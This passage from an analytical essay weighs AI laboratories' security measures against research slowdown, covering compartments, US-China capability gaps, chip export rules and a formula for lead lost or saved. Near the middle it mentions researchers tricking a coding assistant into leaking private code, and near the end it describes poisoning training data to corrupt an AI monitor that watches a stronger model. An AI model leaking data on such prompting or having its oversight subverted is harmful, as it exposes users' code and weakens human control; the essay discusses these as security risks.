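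That is fewer than two departures a year for every 100 people. If 100 of the 1,000 people who know a laboratory's methods are Chinese nationals (Hendrycks and colleagues give a share of at least a tenth), one of them would move to China about every seven months. The true interval could be quite different, because the study wasn't limited to staff of frontier laboratories and some who left went to universities. Excluding Chinese researchers to prevent these few departures would lose the work of the large majority who stay.

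DeepSeek has benefited from American training, though much of it may have been ordinary university research. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) found that the 80 DeepSeek researchers who had ever had an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, and that most of them are now in China. This does not show that American laboratories are losing most of their Chinese staff, because the study started with people who had contributed to a Chinese company's work, many of whom would be expected to have gone to China.

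Chinese companies also don't depend on hiring from American laboratories. Fortune (2026) pointed out in January that DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models without competing for the same pool of talent. Chinese companies can also read published research, some of which is joint work. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Microsoft alone has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important AI papers since 2018.

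More researchers could move to China. A Stanford study counted 1,409 scientists of all kinds returning there in 2022, up from 31 in 2004, Times Higher Education reports. Many Chinese researchers also say that visa problems have made it harder to work in the United States. For now, though, lawful moves look like a slow way for information to reach China. A spy who stays in the job and reports every month would pass on far more recent information than a researcher who leaves once.

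### What it would take to keep know-how in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker that RAND uses for its weight security levels. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The main protection is compartmentalization, which limits how much any one person can give away.

| Level | How staff share information | Other new rules |
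|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special limits | Private test versions of the company's AI, software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter | No personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Isolated networks, travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
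| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work, restricted travel, living quarters on site |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which impose little burden, and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical protection, such as soundproof rooms. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered it essential.

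They also disagreed about whether protecting a company's insights is worth strict measures that would hurt productivity. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that the damage to productivity would be high.

Security and productivity conflict more sharply for insights than for weights. From SL2 upwards, RAND's security levels require a company to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and this one rule prevents many attacks. Insights can't be confined this way, so the rules that protect them have to cover most of researchers' daily work. In a laboratory that tried to protect both weights and insights, the rules for insights would probably cause most of the slowdown.

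Unlike many other security rules, compartments also waste chips, because a team that doesn't hear about another team's failed experiment may run it again. If a fifth of a laboratory's experiments repeated work done in another compartment, the laboratory would waste a fifth of its researchers' time and a fifth of its chips. Research would slow by 20%, or 2.4 months a year. That is twice the loss if researchers lost the same time but the chips stayed fully productive. If only one experiment in 20 were a repeat, the loss would be 0.6 months a year.

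AI assistants make compartments harder to maintain. An assistant that has read all of a company's code can reveal one team's methods to another, or to an intruder. In 2025 researchers showed that they could trick GitHub's coding assistant into leaking code from private projects. A laboratory could give each compartment a separate assistant, but each assistant would have less information and so be less useful.

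Automation could also help, because fewer people would need to know the secrets. Dean expects it to let companies silo their remaining staff much more strictly. Even then, Dean doesn't expect secrets to be fully protected against top-priority state operations until 2028, later than weights.

The strictest rules could also backfire. Researchers who don't want to live on site or have their travel restricted can resign, and they take what they know to their next employer.

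### What a rival needs besides the idea

An idea is worth little without the chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacks them could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer or use it to improve one ability. A criminal gang might be able to run a stolen model but couldn't train one, so leaked know-how is less dangerous in its hands than leaked weights.

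This is less reassuring in the case of Chinese laboratories, which have the engineers and some of the chips. On the earlier figures, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would be about 15 months behind if its methods were a year old, and ten months behind if it knew everything the leader knows.

Suppose leaks let that rival learn the leader's methods after six months, and strict compartments would extend the delay to a year. The lead would then grow by about 2.4 months and stay there. If the compartments slowed research by 20%, the leader would lose that gain within a year, then fall further each year behind where it would have been without them. If they slowed research by 5%, the leader would come out ahead for four years. The strictest protection for all know-how therefore makes sense only for a short period, unless a laboratory can provide it with very little duplicated work.

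Protecting a few insights is more promising. A laboratory could adopt the easy measures of the second level for everyone, and compartmentalize only the methods that would help a rival most and that the rival is unlikely to discover soon. A technique that other laboratories will find within weeks isn't worth compartmentalizing.

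## How quickly rivals catch up by their own work

A rival that steals nothing and hires nobody from the leader still eventually reaches the leader's present position, because it does its own research and can watch what the leader achieves. A theft can save the rival at most the time this takes, which was mostly between three and seven months in measurements from the second half of 2026.

### The current figures

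Most of these measurements compare the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, with the best closed model on general sale. The best open models are Chinese, so people often treat this gap as China's lag behind America. That may overstate the lag, because some Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out.

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open model, he counted the days from when a closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

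Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability and has a version for cybersecurity. Barry used the cybersecurity version in October for *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that figure in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

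Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so their lead is 4.4 months (0.8 of a doubling).

Some people give a figure without publishing a method. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Amodei's estimate comes from the November essay that StanislavKrym quotes.

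| Source | Date (2026) | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | Progress Index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January | General capability index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| David Sacks | June | Judgement | 6–9 months |
| Amodei | November | Judgement | Rarely more than 6–12 months |

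### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends most on the choice of test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (July 2026) measured Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and, based on preliminary results, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index.

More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese models do well. Epoch AI instead estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the scores together, so a model can't rise far by doing well on many easy tests. The blogger thinks the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's index measures general ability, which seems fair.

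Whether the gap grew or shrank also depends on the index. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, while Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind in 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 other tests, finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly. GLM-5.3 was available by August, so it was only about four or five months behind on hacking when it came out, although Barry's figure for October is six to seven months.

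All the measured gaps leave out unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Counting from the announcement therefore understates Anthropic's lead by six weeks. But Chinese laboratories may also have better models than they have released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good".

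Amodei's figure of "rarely more than" 6 to 12 months is an upper limit, so it is compatible with an average of four months. It may also differ from the other figures because Amodei knows what Anthropic has in house and outsiders don't.

Estimates also differ in whether they measure past gaps or forecast future ones. In July, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index between late December and March, about 9 to 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Raschka's data allow a rough check of this forecast on a different index, the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, came out on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, had its weights released on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 and about seven months after Mythos Preview. The forecast could still prove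 right on Epoch AI's index, but on the Progress Index the Chinese model caught up sooner than scaling01 expected.

### Whether benchmarks flatter followers

Developers can see the questions on public tests and tune their models to them, deliberately or not. Followers have a particular reason to do so, because a high score is the quickest way to show customers that they have caught up. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, the public ones understate the gap by about four months.

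A company also chooses which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 tests for Kimi K3, and 24 of them measured vision or agent tasks. None measured hacking, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its hard mathematics test, FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Followers also seem to fall further behind on longer and less familiar work. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. But in a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report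 that open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which the best closed models did well.

Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is based on task lengths, and it is close to the result on ordinary tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its setup to get the most out of them. Kimi K3 matched the best American model at writing fast code for AI chips, which is useful in AI research.

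Benchmarks probably understate how far behind followers are, by between a few weeks and four months. For the skills that matter most to a laboratory's lead, such as doing research for hours without help, about six months is a more reasonable estimate of the public gap than three.

### How following works

A rival first learns from the leader that something can be done. If the leader has to try eight methods at full scale before one works, a rival that knows which one worked can skip the other seven and needs only an eighth of the computing power. Rivals usually learn less than that from an announcement, but they at least learn that the search is worth funding.

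In April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted partners. By September *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Restricting access gave defenders a head start of a few months. Z.ai may have been working towards this ability regardless of Anthropic's announcement.

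Published papers and open models supply many of the methods. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek moved very quickly to a new kind of model with R1, while Moonshot built Kimi K3 by scaling up known methods with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI. But none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the full recipe for the training data, so a follower has to work that part out or copy it by distillation.

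Finally, according to the RAND figures cited earlier, better methods cut the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance to about a third each year. In the table, which uses invented units, the leader trains a model with 100 units of computing power, and the rival has 10.

| Time since the leader's model | Units needed for the same level | Rival's units if it adds no chips | Rival's units if they grow fivefold a year |
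|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 58 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 months | 40 | 10 | 38 |
| 12 months | 33 | 10 | 50 |
| 24 months | 11 | 10 | 250 |

Better methods alone shrink the rival's tenfold disadvantage to about threefold after a year and almost eliminate it after two. If the rival also adds chips as fast as developers did up to 2023, it matches the leader's old model in just over ten months.

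By then the leader has a better model. If both keep growing at the same rate, the rival stays ten months behind, however cheap last year's level becomes. The formula used earlier for distillation's saving gives this lag too:

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

Here *r* is the ratio of the leader's computing power to a rival's, and *g* is the yearly growth in effective computing power (15 in the table).

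### Chips as the main limit

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. At that ratio, about seven to one, the formula gives a lag of nearly nine months, longer than most of the measured gaps. Distillation could account for two to five months of the difference, on the earlier estimate. Chinese companies also use chips outside China, which the 10% doesn't include, and the benchmarks may overstate their models' abilities. The ratio between countries is only a rough guide, because the lag depends on how much computing power each laboratory can put into its best model.

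Chips also don't guarantee a place near the front. Amazon makes its own AI chips, but its open model Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google has plenty of chips too, but it was behind the leading Chinese laboratories in scaling01's July comparison on the Intelligence Index. It recovered within months. In October its Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out.

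Until November, Chinese companies could legally avoid part of the chip shortage by renting access to chips, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. BIS (2026), the agency that enforces American export controls, says the rule brings limits on remote use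 closer to the existing limits on shipping chips.

A Chinese laboratory that lost this access entirely might release major models less often. Its average lag would rise even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose each major release comes out three months behind. With a release every six months, the lag rises from three months to nine before the next one, and averages six. With one release a year, it rises to 15 months and averages nine. The actual increase would depend on smaller updates between major releases and on how much having fewer chips weakened each model. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese laboratories released good models in between.

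It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule. Chinese companies may also keep some access through licences or smuggling.

### Anthropic's two scenarios and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Anthropic's May paper treats chips as the decisive limit on Chinese laboratories. It says they have excellent researchers and plenty of energy and data, but stay close only by evading chip controls and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both. If it didn't, Chinese models would be a few months behind, or level.

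Anthropic argues that China's own chip industry is far behind, citing an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that better methods can't replace chips, because laboratories need chips to run the experiments that find them. As AI models take over more of the research, the laboratory with more chips should find better methods faster.

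In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei made a milder version of the claim, writing that distillation can bring China "to within a few months of the US frontier" but not level with it.

The formula suggests that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible but ambitious. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China. With *g* at 15, that produces a lag of between ten and eleven months, two months longer than a ratio of seven to one would give. A lag of 12 months would need a ratio of 15 to one, and 24 months a ratio of 225 to one. Slower growth lengthens the lag, because rivals then take longer to make up the same gap in computing power. If computing power for training now grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Bogaart and colleagues give for new AI computing capacity, a ratio of 11 to one produces a lag of about 14 months. A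 two-year lead would need something more, such as the self-reinforcing advantage in methods that Anthropic expects.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University (not the Google engineer convicted of theft), disputes seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He first objects to the deadline for AI smarter than almost all humans, which has moved from 2026 or 2027, as Amodei expected in January 2025, to 2028 in the May paper. Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

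Ding's more important objection is that a new ability takes a long time to change a country's power. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly, and electricity took decades to transform armed forces. China is also slow to adopt technology it already has. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though the country has large domestic suppliers. If AI takes ten years or more to change a country's power, a lead of a few months matters little, and chip controls give China a decade to build its own industry.

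Ding's criticism is mostly about how much a lead matters, and does little to dispute Anthropic's claim that limited access to chips holds Chinese laboratories back. If he is right, strict security and theft both matter less. He also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer, citing a formal model of an AI race in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger.

Ding's historical evidence applies well to armies and whole economies, which have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. It applies less well to hacking or AI research, where a few people can use a new model immediately. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Ding considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself, though a reader complained that his post barely discusses it. He expects even AI that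 builds AI to need slow changes in how organisations work. His example is an OpenAI team of three engineers who had AI write all their code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

Anthropic's public models have improved quickly since Ding wrote. They gained 14 points on Epoch AI's index between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, a faster rate than the 25 points a year that scaling01 had calculated for Anthropic in July. This makes it less likely that very capable AI is far off, but it doesn't show how fast the rest of the world will adopt it.

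### What a short gap changes

If Chinese laboratories match public models on their own after about four months, stealing one gains them four months at most. Stealing an unreleased model gains them more time. A thief who took Mythos Preview on 24 February would have had its hacking abilities about half a year before GLM-5.3 offered something similar. GLM-5.3 still scores five points lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

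A short gap can also mean that the follower relies heavily on the leader. A rival that only reproduces what the leader has shown to work can't overtake the leader and slows down when the leader does, so a leader slowed by strict security loses less ground to that rival.

The trends don't show how far Chinese laboratories depend on American ones for direction. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, which they couldn't do by only following, but on Epoch AI's index the lines never cross. If Chinese models catch up to just behind the leader and then stop gaining, they probably depend on it for direction. If one of them moves ahead across a wide range of private tests, American laboratories can no longer assume that China will slow down when they do.

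## The two losses in one calculation

A laboratory deciding whether to adopt strict security for the coming year can estimate both losses in months of lead and compare them. The calculation here is illustrative and its results are rough, because nobody has measured most of the inputs, but it shows which guesses matter most.

### The lead that security uses up

$$\text{lead lost to security} = (1-c)(d + sT)$$

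Here *d* is the one-off delay in months while the laboratory installs its defences, *s* is the share of research speed it loses afterwards, and *T* is the number of months it works under the new rules. A laboratory that stops for half a month and then works 10% slower for a year ends up 1.7 months behind where it would have been. If its rival is fully independent, *c* is zero and the lead shrinks by the full 1.7 months.

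The right value of *d* depends on what "lead" means. For Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, *d* is 1.4 months if lead means the date of the next model, but only about 0.1 months if it means progress towards dangerous capabilities, based on Lifland's estimate of two to three days.

The remaining term, *c*, is the share of the leader's delay that a dependent rival also suffers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, suggests a value. The follower in the model starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge passed on from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, whereas a rival that covered the same ground unaided at the leader's pace would need six. If the lead would otherwise have stayed the same, the leader therefore loses an average of half a month of its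 lead for every month it stops, and *c* averages 0.5. This is lower than 81% because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

Gan took both figures, six months and 12 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so 0.5 is an assumption about a scenario. That value would be far too high for a stronger rival. When Gan gives the follower as many chips as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months.

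### The lead that security saves

$$\text{expected lead saved} = (p_0 - p_1)\,k\,G$$

The chance of a theft during the *T* months is *p*<sub>0</sub> without strict security and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it. *G* is the gap in months between the leader's best model and the rival's, and *k* is the share of the thief's gain that lasts after the rival would have caught up on its own.

The chances of theft are the hardest inputs to estimate, because with no confirmed theft on record, nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. It helps to separate the chance that a state makes a serious attempt from the chance that the attempt works. Suppose the chance of an attempt within a year is 50%, and that an attempt would always succeed against present defences but only 20% of the time against strict security. Then *p*<sub>0</sub> is 50%, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 10%, and strict security lowers the chance of theft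 by 40 percentage points.

One success in five is the weaker end of what Greenblatt meant by state-proof security in the discussion under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*. But a 50% chance of theft in a year is twice the top of the earlier range of one in eight to one in four, so these values favour security.

The value of *k* depends on how much the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. If it doubles the speed, half the gain lasts. Greenblatt pointed out in the same discussion that "10x" research could mean ten times the labour or ten times the progress. He thought that fully state-proof security might matter less in the first case. Ten times the labour gives about three times the progress by the rough formula for research speed, so a thief would keep two-thirds of the gap. With ten times the progress, it would keep nine-tenths.

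### A base case and its variations

Suppose the gap is six months, half the thief's gain lasts, and strict security achieves the 40-point reduction in the chance of theft. Suppose also that the laboratory works under strict security for 12 months with no one-off delay, and that its rival is fully independent. Security then saves 0.4 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.2 months of lead. A 10% slowdown over those 12 months loses the same amount, so strict security preserves more lead than it loses only if it slows research by less than 10%.

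Setting the two losses equal gives the largest slowdown worth accepting in any other case:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{(p_0-p_1)\,k\,G}{1-c} - d\right)$$

| Change to the base case | Expected lead saved | Largest slowdown that pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 months | 10% |
| Gap of 3 months | 0.6 months | 5% |
| Gap of 12 months, and the whole gain lasts | 4.8 months | 40% |
| Half the leader's delay also slows the rival | 1.2 months | 20% |
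| Security lowers the chance of theft by 20 points | 0.6 months | 5% |
| One-off delay of 2 to 3 days | 1.2 months | About 9% |
| One-off delay of six weeks | 1.2 months | None |

The six-week delay alone loses more lead than it saves, 1.4 months compared with 1.2. If the rival is half dependent on the leader, the delay loses only 0.7 months, and the laboratory could also accept a lasting slowdown of about 8%.

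The case for strict security is much weaker with the earlier, lower estimates of theft. If the chance of theft is between one in eight and one in four a year, and strict security still stops four in five attempts, it saves only 0.3 to 0.6 months of lead. The limit is then between 2.5% and 5%, and the two-hour wait for signed code in the earlier example would alone slow research by about 8%.

Strict security may also stop fewer thefts than its designers expect. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that replacing outside software with in-house tools can introduce flaws that are more likely to go unnoticed than those in popular public tools, because few people use a new internal tool. According to the post, AI will probably help find these flaws, but the problem is likely to last at least a couple of years. If *p*<sub>1</sub>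 were 30% instead of 10%, the limit in the base case would fall to 5%.

At the other extreme, Brundage calls a 50% slowdown "simply untenable" for a company with close competitors. The formula also supports that conclusion for the country. A year at half speed loses six months of lead against an independent rival. With a six-month gap, security could make up for that loss only by preventing a theft that was otherwise certain and whose full gain would have lasted.

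The result also depends on how long the rules stay in force. Over three years at the same yearly odds, the chance of at least one theft is 88% without strict security and 27% with it. If only one theft matters, security saves about 1.8 months of lead in total, and the limit falls to 5%. If the lead recovers fully after each theft and the thief tries to steal the next model too, the limit stays at 10%. The limit is probably between these two figures, because the next thief has less to gain once a theft has shortened the lead.

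### Counting a leak twice

The measured gap of six months already reflects what Chinese laboratories gain from distilling American models, employing people who trained in America and doing their own research. Subtracting the two to five months that distillation may be worth would therefore count distillation twice. Subtracting the midpoint, 3.5 months, would reduce *G* to 2.5 and cut the base-case limit from 10% to about 4%, even though the actual gap had not changed.

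America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months". That is the right direction for the adjustment, but the formula should use the larger figure only if American companies have stopped the distillation.

If they did stop it, they would have to change *c* as well. Suppose the gap, *G*, grew from 6 to 9.5 months while the rival's dependence on the leader, *c*, fell from 0.5 to 0.2. A theft would then do more damage, but so would slower research, because less of the delay would carry over to the rival. The two effects almost cancel out, and the largest worthwhile slowdown stays at 20%. Raising *G* without lowering *c* would exaggerate the case for strict security.

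Reducing both *G* and *k* to account for the rival's own research also counts that research twice. *G* should be the gap on the day the thief gets the model working, and the rival's later progress should affect only *k*.

Double counting can also favour strict security, if it is credited with savings that simpler defences already provide. In the base case, a laboratory without strict security expects to lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5 months to theft. Suppose it first adopts the upload limit from the earlier example, which cuts a thief's head start from 6 months to 2.8. Even if every theft still succeeds, the expected loss falls by 0.8 months, to 0.7, with little effect on research. Adding strict security saves only about 0.6 months more, so it is worthwhile only if it slows research by less than about 5%. A laboratory that already has good basic security should base its calculation on the chance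 of theft and the gap that remain after those measures.

### Which values each view assumes

The three views of security can all use the same formula, because they disagree mainly about what to put into it.

| View | Values that fit it | Expected lead saved in a year | Largest slowdown that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft loses more lead than security | *G* = 12, *k* = 1, chance of theft down by 40 points | 4.8 months | 40% |
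| State-proof security loses more lead than it saves | *G* = 6, *k* = 0.5, chance of theft down by 10 points | 0.3 months | 2.5% |
| Most of the advantage leaks without theft | *G* = 3, *k* = 0.25, chance of theft down by 40 points | 0.3 months | 2.5% |

The people most worried about theft use a large gap and assume that nearly all of the gain lasts. With these values, Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months and saves 4.8 months. With AI Lab Watch's threefold speed-up, *k* is about two-thirds and the limit is 27%, which is still generous.

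Critics of state-proof security make two claims, which affect different parts of the formula. The first is that a top state will get in anyway, in which case security barely changes the chance of theft. The second is that strict rules would nearly stop research, as jbash expects, in which case *s* is close to 1 and a year under them loses almost 12 months. Someone who accepts only the second claim should keep the 40-point reduction in the chance of theft, and has to show a slowdown of more than 10% for the criticism to hold.

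Brundage doesn't fully accept either claim. He says most individual measures have nowhere near a 50% effect, and that companies could make them less burdensome by sharing research and publishing what works. In the base case, if protecting only the weights slowed research by 5%, it would lose 0.6 months of lead and save 1.2 months.

People who think most of the advantage leaks anyway use a small gap, but their choice of *c* should depend on why the gap is small. If it is small because rivals distil the leader's models, *c* might be 0.5, and the limit in the last row doubles to 5%. If it is small because rivals do good research themselves, *c* is close to zero and the limit stays at 2.5%.

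Weight security also does little to stop methods from leaking through people. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic breakthroughs to matter more within a few years than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, an advantage of more than 10 or 20 months by the earlier conversion. RAND similarly warns that the leak of such insights "could compress years of AI progress" for a rival. A month saved by guarding weights would be small compared with losses of that size, but the laboratory would still benefit from it.

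### Why a late month can matter more

The formula gives every month of lead the same weight. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and covers the second half of that distance in about the last three months. By Gan's equations, a six-month lead covers about 20% of the distance at month 12 and about 70% at month 18. A theft near the end would therefore give away far more capability than one a few months earlier, even if the lead in months were the same.

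Delays also matter more near the end. If the leader stops all capabilities research for six weeks at the start, Gan's equations imply that it finishes only about two weeks late, because it keeps accumulating chips during the pause and so does the later work faster. If it stops for six weeks when it is six weeks from finishing, it finishes more than five weeks late. This is a good reason to install disruptive defences early, although the exact numbers depend on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months.

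### Unreleased models, terrorists and sabotage

The six-month gap is between public models, and *G* is larger for an unreleased one. If a laboratory uses a model in-house for six weeks before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the gap on the first day of in-house use is about 7.4 months, and the limit in the base case rises to 12%. If the laboratory holds the model back for five months, the gap is 11 months and the limit is 18%.

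Defences against states also keep out terrorists and criminals, who may do great harm with a model without affecting anyone's lead. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that reducing the number of groups able to steal a model is worthwhile even if the best intelligence services could still steal it, since a state that did so would have its own reasons to keep the model from terrorists. The formula omits this benefit, but a laboratory can get much of it at SL3, without the strictest measures.

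Strict security may also protect the leader's own research from sabotage. Dean forecasts that Chinese sabotage will slow the leading American company by 1% in December 2026 and by 5% a year later. Averaged over 2027, that is a loss of about ten days. If strict security prevented all of it, the limit in the base case would rise from 10% to nearly 13%. The loss could be larger without the security that Dean expects the company to have by then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a developer may lose a substantial part of its lead to operations less ambitious than stealing weights.

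But measures against theft may do little to prevent sabotage. According to the Apollo Research member's post, a laboratory can restrict what leaves its network much more easily than what enters it, because training needs large amounts of outside data. An attacker could plant material in that data to corrupt the AI monitor that watches a more powerful model. The post describes this as much easier than stealing weights from a laboratory with reasonable security.

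### What the lead is for

A month of lead reduces the risk from AI only if the leader uses it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a plan in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to make its models safe. With strong US government support, the time available is one to three years. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and a company that will slow down for several months but still take large risks to win. It acknowledges that this is not enough time to ensure a high degree of safety.

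A company that plans to slow down for safety can install security during the same months, as Anthropic did with its six weeks. The part of *d* that overlaps with the slowdown then uses up no extra lead. If a company intends to race no matter how large its lead is, security gives it a commercial or national advantage but not much safety.

Strict security can also slow the safety work that the lead was meant for. According to the post on the security gap, it would slow safety research at least as much as capabilities research, and perhaps more. Much of today's safety work consists of testing the newest models, which requires the wide access that strict security takes away. Suppose security slows capabilities research by 5% and safety research by 20% for a year. In the base case, the laboratory gains a net 0.6 months of lead but loses 2.4 months of safety work. It could make up the difference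 by moving more people and chips to safety, but that would slow its capabilities research further.
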